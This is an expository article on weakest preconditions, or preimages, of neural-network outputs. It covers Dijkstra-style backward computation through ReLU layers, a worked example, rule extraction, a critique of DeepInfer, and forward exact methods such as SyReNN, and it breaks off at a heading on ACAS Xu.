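# Weakest preconditions of neural-network outputs: which inputs lead a network to a given decision

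## What is the weakest precondition of a network's output?

The weakest precondition of a neural network's output is the set of all inputs that lead the network to that output. Usually one asks about a region of outputs, such as every output that counts as the answer "cat", and a limited range of inputs, such as photographs of a certain size. The weakest precondition is then the set of all inputs in that range that the network maps into that region. The term comes from program verification, the field concerned with proving that programs behave as intended. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) applied it to trained networks in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, and much of the later work calls the same set a preimage. Testing cannot establish the whole set, because it covers one input at a time and there are usually infinitely many inputs.

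### Networks, output regions and domains

After training, a network is a fixed function f that takes n real numbers and returns m real numbers. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes it as a graph in which every node performs one operation on the numbers that reach it. Many networks need only two kinds of operation. An affine map multiplies its inputs by constants, then adds the products and a further constant. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network that alternates the two is a ReLU network. The constants come from training, but we don't need to know how training chose them to analyze what the finished function does.

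When the network is a classifier, its outputs are scores, one for each class, and the decision is the class with the largest score. If three scores come out as 0.2, 1.7 and −0.4, the decision is class 2. The outputs for which class i wins form the set

Y_i = {y : y_i ≥ y_j for every other class j}.

This is the typical output region (the set Y of outputs one asks about). An output tied for first place belongs to both classes' regions if the inequality is ≥ and to neither if it is >. Sotoudeh and Thakur use both conventions in different examples. One of their test cases is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that turn the positions and velocities of two aircraft into scores for five possible manoeuvres. The original ACAS Xu networks pick the lowest score, but reversing the signs in the last layer makes it the highest, so the same definition applies. An output region need not correspond to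 a class. For example, Albarghouthi discusses a requirement, for the same kind of aircraft system, that the score for doing nothing stay below 1500 when the other aircraft is far away. The output region is then the set of outputs in which that score is below 1500.

The question must also be limited to a set X of inputs, called the domain of interest. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a hypothetical network that predicts a person's risk of cancer from age and the percentage of close relatives who have died of the disease. The network returns a number even for an age of 1,000 and a percentage of 110, but no such people exist. A researcher concerned with children would limit the domain further, to ages under ten.

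### Preconditions of programs

A precondition is a condition on the state of a program before it runs, and a postcondition is a condition on the state afterwards. A precondition P, a program C and a postcondition Q form a Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}. The triple is true when every terminating run of C that starts in a state satisfying P ends in a state satisfying Q. A true triple can still be of little use, because a P that is too restrictive excludes starting states from which C would also have reached Q, as King, Koutavas and Kovács (2025) note in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning*.

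Hoare had worked with sufficient preconditions. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, Dijkstra (1975) sought conditions that were both necessary and sufficient, which he called weakest. He wrote wp(S, R) for the condition on the initial state under which the program S is certain to finish and leave R true. One of his examples is a program that must store the larger of x and y in the variable m. The postcondition R is that m equals x or y and is at least as large as both. To find when the single instruction m := x achieves this, Dijkstra replaces m with x throughout R and simplifies the result to x ≥ y, so the instruction works exactly when that condition holds.

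The condition x ≥ y + 10 would also guarantee the right result. It is stronger than x ≥ y, meaning that it implies x ≥ y but x ≥ y does not imply it, so fewer pairs of numbers satisfy it. A weaker condition admits more states, so the weakest precondition is the largest set of states that lead to the desired result. The empty set is also a precondition, because it contains no state that could lead to a different result. Sotoudeh and Thakur call it the strongest precondition and remark that it is not particularly useful.

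### The definition for networks

Albarghouthi writes properties of networks as triples of the same form. A typical property says that the network gives an image c the same class as every image x whose pixels each differ from those of c by at most 0.1. A person chooses the precondition in advance, and verification means proving that it suffices or finding a counterexample. In his toy example, the function adds 1 to x, the postcondition is that the result is at most 1, and the proposed precondition is x ≤ 0.1. The triple is false, since x = 0.1 gives 1.1. This counterexample refutes the proposed precondition but doesn't show which one would be correct. The weakest precondition, x ≤ 0, supplies the correct condition and also shows that the counterexamples are all the values of x above 0 and up to 0.1.

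For a network f, a domain of interest X and an output region Y, a precondition is any subset P of X such that f(x) lies in Y for every x in P. Sotoudeh and Thakur write Pre for any set with this property. The weakest precondition is

WPre(f, X, Y) = {x in X : f(x) in Y}.

When f and X are fixed, we can simply write WPre(Y). *PREMAP* (2024), a later work on approximating such sets, defines the same set but calls it the "restricted preimage" because it is restricted to X. Its example is a network that sorts points of a square into four parking lots. The restricted preimage of "the first score is at least as large as the other three" is the part of the square that the network labels as lot 1. A preimage exists even if the network has no inverse. If many inputs share one output, they all belong to its preimage.

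There is exactly one largest precondition. To prove this, let U be the union of all preconditions, of which there is at least one, the empty set. Any x in U belongs to some precondition, so x is in X and f(x) is in Y. Hence U is itself a precondition, and it contains every other. If a precondition V also contained every other, U and V would contain each other and so be equal. U is also the set in the formula, since every member of U satisfies the formula and, conversely, if x is in X and f(x) is in Y, then {x} is a precondition, so x is in U. The argument also shows that a subset of X is a precondition exactly when it lies inside WPre(Y). *Access Hoare Logic* (Beckmann and Setzer, 2025) defines the weakest precondition of a program by this property.

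The proof assumes only that f is a function, so it doesn't help describe the set. It is easy to check whether a given input belongs to the set by running the network and looking at the output. It is harder to find a finite description of the whole set that would let us tell whether it is empty, how large it is and where its boundaries are. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that for arbitrary functions and regions, even a union of convex shapes may not represent the set.

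### Necessary as well as sufficient

Ordinary verification checks only that a precondition is sufficient, so it can miss faults like the one in Beckmann and Setzer's example of a hotel door lock. The lock stores one electronic key. A guest's card carries two, the previous guest's and a new one, and the lock's program should open the door if either matches. The program does this when read as the programmer intended, but its text is ambiguous, and on another reading the final instruction grants access whatever the card contains. The precondition "one of the keys matches" is sufficient for access on both readings, so the Hoare triple is true of both the correct program and the faulty one. The weakest precondition, however, is "one of the keys matches" for the correct program and every state for the faulty one.

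Beckmann and Setzer build a logic of necessary preconditions and prove that, for a deterministic program that halts on every input, the weakest sufficient condition and the strongest necessary condition are the same. A trained network is such a program, so every sufficient condition for its output to fall in Y is a subset of WPre(Y), and every necessary condition contains WPre(Y). Approximations can therefore be made from inside or from outside, and the two kinds give different guarantees.

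### Laws, and the matter of termination

Several rules follow directly from the definition. In each, Y and Z are output regions for the same network and domain X.

- Monotonicity: if Y is contained in Z, then WPre(Y) is contained in WPre(Z).
- Intersection: WPre(Y ∩ Z) = WPre(Y) ∩ WPre(Z).
- Union: WPre(Y ∪ Z) = WPre(Y) ∪ WPre(Z).
- Complement: the weakest precondition of "not in Y" is X minus WPre(Y).

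Each of these rules follows from writing out what membership means. For instance, an input x lies in WPre(Y ∩ Z) when f(x) is in both Y and Z, which means that x lies in both WPre(Y) and WPre(Z). The intersection rule lets one compute a class's region one rival at a time, by finding where class 1 beats class 2, where it beats class 3, and so on, then intersecting the results. The union rule covers questions such as where the network recommends a right turn, weak or strong. Monotonicity implies that requiring class 1 to win by a margin can only shrink its region.

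Dijkstra stated the first three rules for programs, along with a "Law of the Excluded Miracle", according to which no initial state is certain to lead to an impossible result. He noted that equality holds in the union rule only if the program is deterministic. For example, his program for finding the position of the largest value in a list may return either position when two values tie. If the list contains just two equal values, neither "position 0" nor "position 1" is guaranteed, but the answer is certain to be one or the other. A network as defined here makes no such choices, so equality holds.

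The complement rule is missing from Dijkstra's list and is false for programs in general. His union rule implies that the states that guarantee Q and the states that guarantee "not Q" together are the states from which a deterministic program is certain to halt. A state from which the program runs forever is therefore in neither group. *A Taxonomy of Hoare-Like Logics* (Verscht and Kaminski, 2024) gives the corrected rule. For deterministic programs, the complement of the weakest precondition of Q is the weakest *liberal* precondition of "not Q", where "liberal" means that runs that never end count as acceptable. Recent work still uses the name "weakest precondition" for both notions. *INVWEAVER* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) requires guaranteed termination, as Dijkstra did, whereas King and colleagues assume termination without proving it.

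For a feed-forward network, every input in X yields an output, so the two notions coincide and the complement rule holds as it stands. This is because Albarghouthi models networks as graphs without cycles, in which a run performs each operation once and then stops. A recurrent network, which feeds a node's output back into the same node, also becomes such a graph once the length of the input is known, because that length fixes the number of repetitions. Having no cycles also avoids a well-known difficulty with loops. King and colleagues note that computing weakest preconditions for programs with loops is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case, and that the method relies on loop invariants. These are assertions that are true before and after every pass through the loop, and they have to be supplied separately.

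This applies to a single pass through the network, or to a number of passes fixed beforehand. Sotoudeh and Thakur study a network that controls a motor to keep a pendulum upright, and they check its behaviour over a fixed number of time steps. A program that called the network until the pendulum came to rest would contain an unbounded loop, so we would again have to ask whether it stops.

One more rule concerns functions applied in sequence. Let f map X into a space B, and let g map B to the final outputs. Then

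WPre(g after f, X, Y) = WPre(f, X, WPre(g, B, Y)),

because g(f(x)) is in Y exactly when f(x) is one of the points that g sends into Y. Dijkstra gave the same rule for two program statements joined by a semicolon. The layers of a network are functions in sequence, so one may in principle start from the output region and work back to the input, a layer at a time.

### The opposite direction

One can also start from the inputs and ask what comes out. The strongest postcondition of a set P of inputs is the set of all outputs that the network produces from it, SPost(f, P) = {f(x) : x in P}. It is the strongest because it is the smallest set of outputs certain to contain every result; the whole output space is also a valid postcondition, and as uninformative as the empty precondition. *Total Outcome Logic* (2024) traces the notion in programming to a 1990 book by Dijkstra and Carel Scholten, and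 refers to the well-known link between the two directions, which mathematicians call a Galois connection. For a network and any P inside X it reads:

SPost(f, P) lies in Y exactly when P lies in WPre(f, X, Y).

Both halves mean that f(x) is in Y for every x in P, so no further proof is needed. When P is the whole domain X, all outputs are acceptable exactly when the weakest precondition is all of X. Either computation can therefore confirm a single property for a fixed set of inputs. If the property fails, however, the strongest postcondition shows which unacceptable outputs occur, whereas the weakest precondition shows which inputs cause them.

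### A network small enough to work by hand

Sotoudeh and Thakur use a network with two inputs, three ReLU units and two outputs to illustrate how one might repair a network's behaviour. It serves equally well for weakest preconditions. The units compute

h1 = ReLU(x2 − x1 − 0.5), h2 = ReLU(x1), h3 = ReLU(x2),

and the two scores are

y1 = h1 + h2 + h3 and y2 = 1 − h2 − h3.

Let the domain of interest X be the square in which both inputs run from −1 to 1, and let the output region be Y = {y1 ≥ y2}, where class 1 wins or ties. The input (−1, 1) is in WPre(Y). At this input, x2 − x1 − 0.5 is 1.5, so h1 = 1.5, while h2 = 0 and h3 = 1. The scores are y1 = 2.5 and y2 = 0, so class 1 wins.

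| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | y1 | y2 | In WPre(Y)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| (−1, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | yes |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

The third input also settles the forward question. Since (0, 0) produces the scores (0, 1), the strongest postcondition of the square does not lie in Y, and the square does not lie in WPre(Y). Other inputs produce the same scores. The first score is zero only if all three units are at zero, which happens wherever x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 and x2 − x1 ≤ 0.5. Within the square, these inequalities define a five-sided region with an area of 7/8, and the network maps every point in it to the same output. The preimage of a single output can therefore have positive area, so no inverse function could recover the input.

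The point (0, 0) is the midpoint between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. WPre(Y) is not convex, because it contains both of these endpoints but not their midpoint. The output region Y is convex, since it is the half of the plane on one side of the line y1 = y2. An affine map alone would give a convex preimage, so the ReLU units cause the non-convexity. No box or other convex set can therefore describe this weakest precondition exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur show that a finite number of convex pieces is always enough for a ReLU network on a bounded polygon, such as this square, and an output region with flat sides.

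## Can it be computed backwards, layer by layer, as for a program?

The weakest precondition can be computed backwards, layer by layer, if the network is a ReLU network. Dijkstra's rule for statements in sequence also holds for layers, so we only need to know how to take a region back through a single layer. Each of the two kinds of layer has a simple rule for this. Together the rules give the exact weakest precondition, but every neuron can double the number of pieces needed to describe it, so most people who have tried the method have approximated some of its steps.

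### The rules for the two kinds of layer

An affine layer takes a vector z and returns Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Suppose the output region consists of all y that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, written Cy ≤ d. To find which z lead there, replace y with Wz + b:

C(Wz + b) ≤ d, or equivalently CWz ≤ d − Cb.

Dijkstra made the same kind of substitution when he replaced m with x in the postcondition of m := x. For the layer, the result is another list of linear inequalities, as long as the old one. This works without inverting W, which has no inverse if its numbers of rows and columns differ. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, give the example of a layer that computes the single number −0.46x1 + 0.32x2 + 2 from two inputs. If the output must lie between 2 and 3, substitution gives 0 ≤ −0.46x1 + 0.32x2 ≤ 1,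 which is an infinite band across the plane.

In a ReLU layer, a neuron is on when its input z_i is at least 0 and off when z_i is at most 0. Each choice of which neurons are on is a separate case, and within a case the layer is affine. For each case, we replace the outputs in the postcondition's inequalities with the neuron's input if it is on and with zero if it is off. We then add the constraints z_i ≥ 0 or z_i ≤ 0 that define the case. The weakest precondition for the layer is the union of the results from all the cases, and a layer of n neurons has up to 2^n of them.

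Forets and Schilling extend their example by putting a two-neuron ReLU layer in front of the band. When both neurons are off, the layer returns (0, 0), which lies in the band, so the whole quadrant where both inputs are negative or zero belongs to the answer. When only the first neuron is on, the band requires −0.46x1 to be at least 0. No positive x1 satisfies this, so this case adds no inputs. When only the second is on, x2 must be at most 3.125. When both are on, the band's inequalities apply unchanged.

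A polyhedron is a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and a polytope is a bounded polyhedron. Both rules turn one polyhedron into finitely many, and the union rule lets us treat each of them separately at the next layer. So the weakest precondition of a polytope is a finite union of polyhedra, and a finite union of polytopes if the domain of interest is a polytope. Without a bounded domain, the pieces can extend to infinity even when the output region is a single point. Forets and Schilling credit the finite-union result to Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, and fill a technical gap so that it covers ReLU networks.

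For k layers of n neurons each, the number of pieces can grow in proportion to 2^(kn). Sotoudeh and Thakur instead work forwards from the domain, dividing it into regions on which the network is affine. The problem is still hard in the worst case, as the next section explains.

### The small network solved

We can now find the whole weakest precondition for the network with three ReLU units, on the square in which x1 and x2 run from −1 to 1. Class 1 wins or ties when y1 ≥ y2, which means h1 + h2 + h3 ≥ 1 − h2 − h3. Collecting terms gives

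h1 + 2h2 + 2h3 ≥ 1.

This takes us back through the last layer. Let z1 = x2 − x1 − 0.5, z2 = x1 and z3 = x2 be the inputs to the three units. Each unit can be on or off, which gives eight cases. If units 1 and 3 are on and unit 2 is off, for example, the inequality becomes z1 + 2z3 ≥ 1. Substituting the first layer turns this into (x2 − x1 − 0.5) + 2x2 ≥ 1, or 3x2 − x1 ≥ 1.5. The other cases work the same way.

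| Units that are on | Area of the case within the square | Condition for class 1 | Area where the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7/8 | 0 ≥ 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/8 | x2 − x1 ≥ 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | x1 ≥ 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | x2 ≥ 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | impossible | none | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 7/8 | 3x2 − x1 ≥ 1.5 | 2/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 7/8 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 | 3/4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/8 | x1 + 3x2 ≥ 1.5 | 1/8 |

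Units 1 and 2 cannot both be on while unit 3 is off, because if x1 is positive and x2 is not, then x2 − x1 − 0.5 is negative and unit 1 is off. Three of the possible cases add no area. With no unit on, the condition is false. With only unit 1 on, the condition requires x2 − x1 to be at least 1.5, but x2 is at most 0 and x1 is at least −1, so x2 − x1 is at most 1. With only unit 3 on, x2 is at most x1 + 0.5 and x1 is at most 0, so the condition holds only at the point (0, 0.5).

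The remaining areas come from elementary geometry. With units 1 and 3 on, for instance, x2 runs from 0.5 + x1/3 up to 1. That is a length of 5/6 at x1 = −1 and 1/2 at x1 = 0, so the average over an interval of width 1 is 2/3. When all three units are on, x2 exceeds 0.5 and the condition always holds. The total is

1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 1/8 = 49/24,

out of an area of 4 for the whole square. The network therefore chooses class 1, or ties, on about 51% of the square.

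The four pieces form a single region, WPre(Y), which contains an input exactly when at least one of x1 ≥ 0.5, x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 and 3x2 − x1 ≥ 1.5 is true. The network assigns the remaining inputs to class 2, and they form a pentagon with corners at (−1, −1), (0.5, −1), (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−1, 1/6). The pentagon is convex because h1 + 2h2 + 2h3 is a sum of convex functions with positive weights. With weights of mixed sign, as in most trained networks, both classes can have non-convex regions.

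The impossible case also shows a weakness of working backwards. At the ReLU layer the case looks possible, because z1 + 2z2 ≥ 1 has many solutions with z1 and z2 positive and z3 negative. The contradiction appears only when we substitute the first layer, because the three z's depend on just two inputs. In a deeper network, we may carry such a piece back through several layers, splitting it each time, before discovering that it is empty. Forets and Schilling noticed in experiments with many neurons per layer that most of the sets were empty.

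The exact answer can still be useful for small networks. Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on 100 points of the curve x²/20 between x = −20 and x = 20, where the curve never rises above 20. They asked which inputs give outputs between 100 and 105. For the true curve, these are the inputs between 44.72 and 45.83, and their negatives. For the network, they are the inputs from 68.46 to 71.48 and from −80.88 to −77.35, so the network rises too slowly outside its training range and isn't symmetrical there. A forward computation could have found these intervals only if someone had known which range of inputs to search. Forets and Schilling also proved that the network never outputs zero or a negative number, by showing that the preimage of those outputs is empty. This result is easy to check by eye here, because the weights and the constant in the last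 layer are all positive.

### Attempts to avoid the doubling

The backward method is older than the ReLU networks it is now used on. In the 1990s, researchers used it for rule extraction, which turns a trained network into if-then rules that a person can read. Most networks then used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, so no finite set of linear inequalities could describe their decisions exactly.

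*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1994) approximates the computation with intervals. It assigns each neuron an interval that must contain its output. Because the sigmoid always increases, applying its inverse to the two ends of an output interval gives the corresponding input interval. The input intervals put linear constraints on the previous layer's outputs. Linear programming, the standard way to maximise a linear expression under linear constraints, then tightens the bounds one at a time. The method passes forwards and backwards through the layers, and the intervals can only shrink.

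To prove a rule of the form "if the input lies in this box, the class is C", Thrun assumes that some input in the box produces a different class. If an interval then becomes empty, no such input exists and the rule is proved. The box is then a precondition in the strict sense, and it is called an under-approximation because it lies inside the weakest precondition. Thrun started with single examples whose class was known and enlarged the box around each one for as long as the proof still succeeded.

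He tested the method on a network that had learned the movements of a robot arm with five joints. Some joint positions would drive the arm into the table, and he wanted rules for telling safe positions from unsafe ones. One rule required only that the second joint's angle be at most 90.5° and the third's at most 27.3°, and it covered 17.1% of all configurations. Others were much narrower:

| Number of rules | Share of all configurations covered |
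|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

These figures count rules for both classes. They do not fit with Thrun's statement that 11 rules cover more than half the space on average. The boundary between the classes is curved, so boxes must get smaller near the boundary, and no finite number of them can fill the space. Each rule requires many runs of linear programming. Because the method treats each layer of weights separately, it can fail to prove a rule that is true. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted whether compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

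Maire replaced the boxes with unions of polyhedra, which he sent back through the layers much as in the calculation above. A smooth function like the sigmoid must first be given a piecewise-affine approximation, but refining it can make the extracted rules as faithful to the network as desired. Breutel, Maire and Hayward took up the method in 2003 in *Extracting interface assertions from neural networks in polyhedral format*. According to Forets and Schilling, that paper added a further approximation, based on nonlinear optimisation, to handle larger networks. Forets and Schilling point out that all of this early work assumed bounded inputs, bounded activations or functions that reach every value. The ReLU did not meet those assumptions, and they extended the approach to cover it.

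*Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) aims to keep the pieces simple by using interpolants, a notion from logic, to compute a new, compact description at every layer. If two conditions A and B can never both be true, an interpolant is a condition that A implies and that contradicts B. It is looser than A, so it may be much simpler.

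Dathathri and colleagues compute an over-approximation of the inputs that lead to a given class, say class 1, meaning a set certain to contain all of them. They first sample inputs that the network assigns to other classes and record the values these produce at every layer. Then they work backwards, computing an interpolant at each layer. A is the condition that the layer's output falls in the set already found for the layer after it, and B is the condition that the layer's input is one of the recorded samples. The interpolant contains every value that leads to class 1 and none of the samples. The proof covers all values, and the samples only keep the set from becoming uselessly large. To get an under-approximation, they apply the same procedure to "not class 1" and take the complement.

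Each proof concerns a single layer, so the running time in their experiments grew almost linearly with the number of layers. But it grew exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, so the networks were small. One had two hidden layers of ten neurons and sorted points of a square into quadrants. For the third quadrant, the over-approximation was a union of five polytopes and the under-approximation a union of two, and the two approximations were close. Both extended outside the true quadrant, which exposed errors in the network. With a somewhat larger network for the same task, the two approximations together were enough to determine, for 49 of 50 points, whether the decision stayed the same throughout a box around the point.

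Dathathri and colleagues also studied a network that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Computing an over-approximation for each action took under five minutes, and each was the union of just two half-spaces. When they replaced the network with a controller that used only the over-approximation for "left", it still got a perfect score. They took this as evidence that the approximation closely matches the network, but the score reflects only the states the cart passed through. The proved inclusions are stronger evidence because they hold throughout the domain. Using them, a solver showed in 0.124 seconds that if the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed are all within 0.1 of zero, the next angular speed is at most 0.5.

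### DeepInfer's use of an inverse

Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, present a tool called DeepInfer and describe it as a weakest-precondition calculus for neural networks. It too goes backwards from the output. Instead of substituting Wx + b into the postcondition, however, it tries to solve for x. For a ReLU layer with the postcondition z ⋈ n, where ⋈ stands for a comparison such as ≤ or ≥, the rule gives the precondition

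x ⋈ γn − b and x ⋈ −γb.

Here γ serves as an inverse of W, and the paper defines it in two ways. The ReLU rule has γ = (WᵀW)⁻¹, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The worked example has γ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ, the usual least-squares inverse, which gives the x for which Wx comes closest to a given vector. This is a sensible way to solve an equation that has no exact solution, but a postcondition such as z ≤ n is an inequality.

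To test the rule on one neuron, let W = −1 and b = 0, so that the neuron computes z = ReLU(−x), and let the postcondition be z ≤ 1. If x ≥ 0, the neuron is off and outputs 0, which satisfies the postcondition. If x < 0, the output is −x, which is at most 1 exactly when x ≥ −1. The weakest precondition is therefore x ≥ −1.

With γ = (WᵀW)⁻¹ = 1, DeepInfer's rule gives x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 0, which reduces to x ≤ 0. This admits x = −5, where the output is 5, and excludes x = 3, where the output is 0. With the least-squares inverse, γ is −1 and the rule gives x ≤ −1. The postcondition holds at only one point in this set, x = −1. The mistake is that the rule doesn't reverse the inequality when dividing by a negative number.

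The rule can give the wrong condition even when the weights are positive. For an affine layer with W = 2 and b = 1, an output of at most 3 requires x ≤ 1. With the least-squares inverse, γ is 1/2, and the expression γn − b, which DeepInfer also uses for affine layers, gives x ≤ 0.5, which is a precondition but not the weakest one. The inverse may also not exist. The second layer in the paper's worked example has 12 inputs and 8 outputs, so WᵀW is a 12-by-12 matrix of rank at most 8 and cannot be inverted. Even with a correct inverse, the rule would produce a separate bound for each input, and no set of separate bounds can express a condition like x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 from our small network.

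DeepInfer's conditions thus need not lie inside the weakest precondition or contain it. They could still be useful as a statistical signal, which is how Ahmed and colleagues use them. They require an output of at least 0.95 and derive a bound for every input feature. They then count how often each feature violates its bound on validation data, and use the average count as a threshold. For new data, DeepInfer compares each feature's count with the threshold and labels the network's prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain according to whether more features fall below or above it.

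They evaluated this on 29 networks trained on four datasets on diabetes, house prices, bank customers and credit. For the more accurate networks, they report a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84, against 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker, an earlier tool that compares a network's internal values with those from training. These figures somewhat overstate DeepInfer's advantage. SelfChecker does not handle networks with a single output of the kind used in many of these tests, so it approved no predictions for 15 of the networks, and it crashed on another five.

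The scores count a correct prediction as a "positive", so they don't directly measure how many errors the tool catches. Recall is the share of correct predictions that the tool approves, and F1 combines it with precision, the share of approved predictions that are correct. For the first diabetes network, the published counts show that DeepInfer approved 33 of the 34 wrong predictions. A tool that approved everything would have had an F1 score within 0.001 of DeepInfer's on that network. Summed over all 29 networks, the counts show that DeepInfer flagged 12% of the wrong predictions (1,552 of 13,341) and 14% of the correct ones (2,202 of 15,631). Most of these cases come from the twelve bank networks, which were right only about half the time on the new data. The counts may not be reliable, though, because one table has 45 flagged predictions for the first diabetes network and another has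 2.

Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between the number of violated bounds and the number of wrong predictions. Much of this correlation probably reflects the size of the test sets. Each bank network had 2,116 test cases with 28 features, whereas the others had at most 292 cases with at most 22 features, so the bank networks could produce far more violations and errors.

High recall and F1 scores would at best show that DeepInfer is a useful predictor of errors, and the error counts cast doubt even on that. They could not show that its conditions guarantee anything about the output, because that requires a proof covering every input that satisfies the conditions. Correcting the rules would also not be enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones, because the postcondition concerns the network's score and not the true label. The exact weakest precondition of "the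 score is at least 0.95" would still include every input that the network misclassifies with a score that high.

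## How is it computed exactly, and for how large a network?

Exact methods for larger networks mostly work forwards, from inputs to outputs. They divide the domain of interest into regions on which the network is affine, then find the part of each region that leads to the desired outputs. In 2019 this took ten to thirteen seconds for a network with 300 ReLU units, but only two of its five inputs varied. When more inputs vary, the published exact results are for much smaller networks. The general problem is NP-hard, and in some cases the answer is too long to write down.

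### A list of regions and affine maps

Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a network f on a domain X by a finite list of pairs,

(P1, F1), (P2, F2), …, (Pk, Fk),

which they call its symbolic representation. Each P is a convex polytope and each F an affine map. The polytopes fill X and overlap only at their boundaries, and f(x) = Fi(x) for every x in Pi. So each Pi is a linear region, a polytope on which the network is a single affine function.

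They build the list one layer at a time with an operation called Extend, which turns the list for the first few layers into the list for those layers and the next one. At the start there is a single pair, made up of X and the map that leaves every input unchanged. For an affine layer, Extend keeps the regions and composes each map with the layer. A ReLU layer may require smaller regions, because no neuron may change sign inside a region. If X is a polygon, Extend proceeds as follows:

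1. Take a polygon from the list and compute the input of every neuron at each corner.
2. If a neuron's input is positive at one corner and negative at another, cut the polygon along the line where that input is zero, and put both parts back on the list.
3. If no neuron changes sign, the polygon is finished. In its affine map, replace the outputs of the neurons that are off with zero.

Checking the corners is enough because each neuron's input is affine on the polygon, so its largest and smallest values occur at corners. If a neuron's input is a at corner V and b at the next corner W, and a and b have opposite signs, then by linear interpolation the cut crosses that edge at V + (a/(a − b))(W − V).

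Our small network has three units, with inputs z1 = x2 − x1 − 0.5, z2 = x1 and z3 = x2. At the corners (−1, −1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1) of the square, z1 is −0.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 1.5. It changes sign on the top edge, a quarter of the way from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), and again on the left edge. The line z1 = 0 therefore cuts the square from (0.5, 1) to (−1, −0.5), into a triangle where unit 1 is on and a pentagon where it is off.

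The line x1 = 0 cuts both of these, giving four polygons. The line x2 = 0 cuts three of the four, giving seven regions. It misses the triangle with corners (0, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0, 1), where units 1 and 2 are on, because x2 is at least 0.5 there. Unlike the backward method, Extend never processes the impossible eighth combination.

### From the list to the weakest precondition

If linear inequalities define the output region Y, the substitution rule for affine layers applies to the whole network, one input region at a time. The resulting inequalities, together with those that define the input region, give a convex polytope, which may be empty. The weakest precondition is the union of these polytopes over all input regions.

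In the small network, for example, the region with units 2 and 3 on has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5). In this region, the network computes y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = 1 − x1 − x2. At the five corners, y1 − y2 is −1, 1, 3, 2 and 0, so the boundary between the classes runs from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5). It cuts off a triangle of area 1/8 and leaves an area of 3/4 for class 1, which matches the backward calculation. The results for the other six regions also match.

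The list doesn't depend on Y, so once we have it, we can find the inputs for every class, or for a new output region, without dividing the domain again. A backward computation has to start over for each new Y. But the forward method also divides parts of the domain that turn out not to matter for the question.

We don't need the intersections if we only want to check whether every input in X leads to an output in a convex set Y. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) note in *SyReNN*, which presents their software for these computations, that running the network on the corners of every region is enough. An affine map sends each polygon to the convex hull of its corners' images, so if the corners land in Y, the whole polygon does.

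### Why two dimensions

A program can store a polytope as a list of inequalities or as a list of corners. Extend cuts polytopes and applies affine maps to them. Cutting is easy with inequalities, since it adds one more to the list, whereas applying a map is easy with corners. For polygons, corners work well for both. If the program lists them in counter-clockwise order, neighbours in the list are the ends of an edge, so the program can find where a cut enters and leaves the polygon.

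In higher dimensions, a list of corners no longer shows directly which of them share an edge or a face. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried tracking all the faces and found the overhead too large. Their software therefore accepts only one- and two-dimensional domains. The network can still have many inputs, as long as the user fixes all but two of them or lets them vary together within a plane.

Corners are also less sensitive to rounding than inequalities. A small error in an inequality's coefficients becomes a large error far along its face, but a small error in a corner just moves that corner slightly. SyReNN uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its answers are exact only up to rounding. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest a second pass with higher precision when this matters.

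Restricting the inputs to a plane also limits the number of regions. Within a polygon on which the earlier layers are affine, each neuron contributes at most one line, and d lines cut a convex polygon into at most 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 pieces. That is 7 pieces for the three units of our example and 1,276 for a layer of 50, although such a layer has 2^50 on/off combinations. For l layers of d neurons, the number of regions is at most (1 + d + d(d − 1)/2)^l. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the worst-case running time as exponential. This bound on the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers but not with their width.

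The bound is lower still on a line, where a layer of d units cuts a segment into at most d + 1 pieces and l such layers produce on the order of d^l at most. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, call the one-dimensional version ExactLine and illustrate it with a made-up network that assesses loan applications from age and income. They follow an applicant from age 20 and an income of $30,000 to age 30 and $50,000. One of the network's two units turns on a third of the way along and the other turns off after two thirds, so three affine pieces describe the network's response over the ten years.

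### The ACAS Xu experiment

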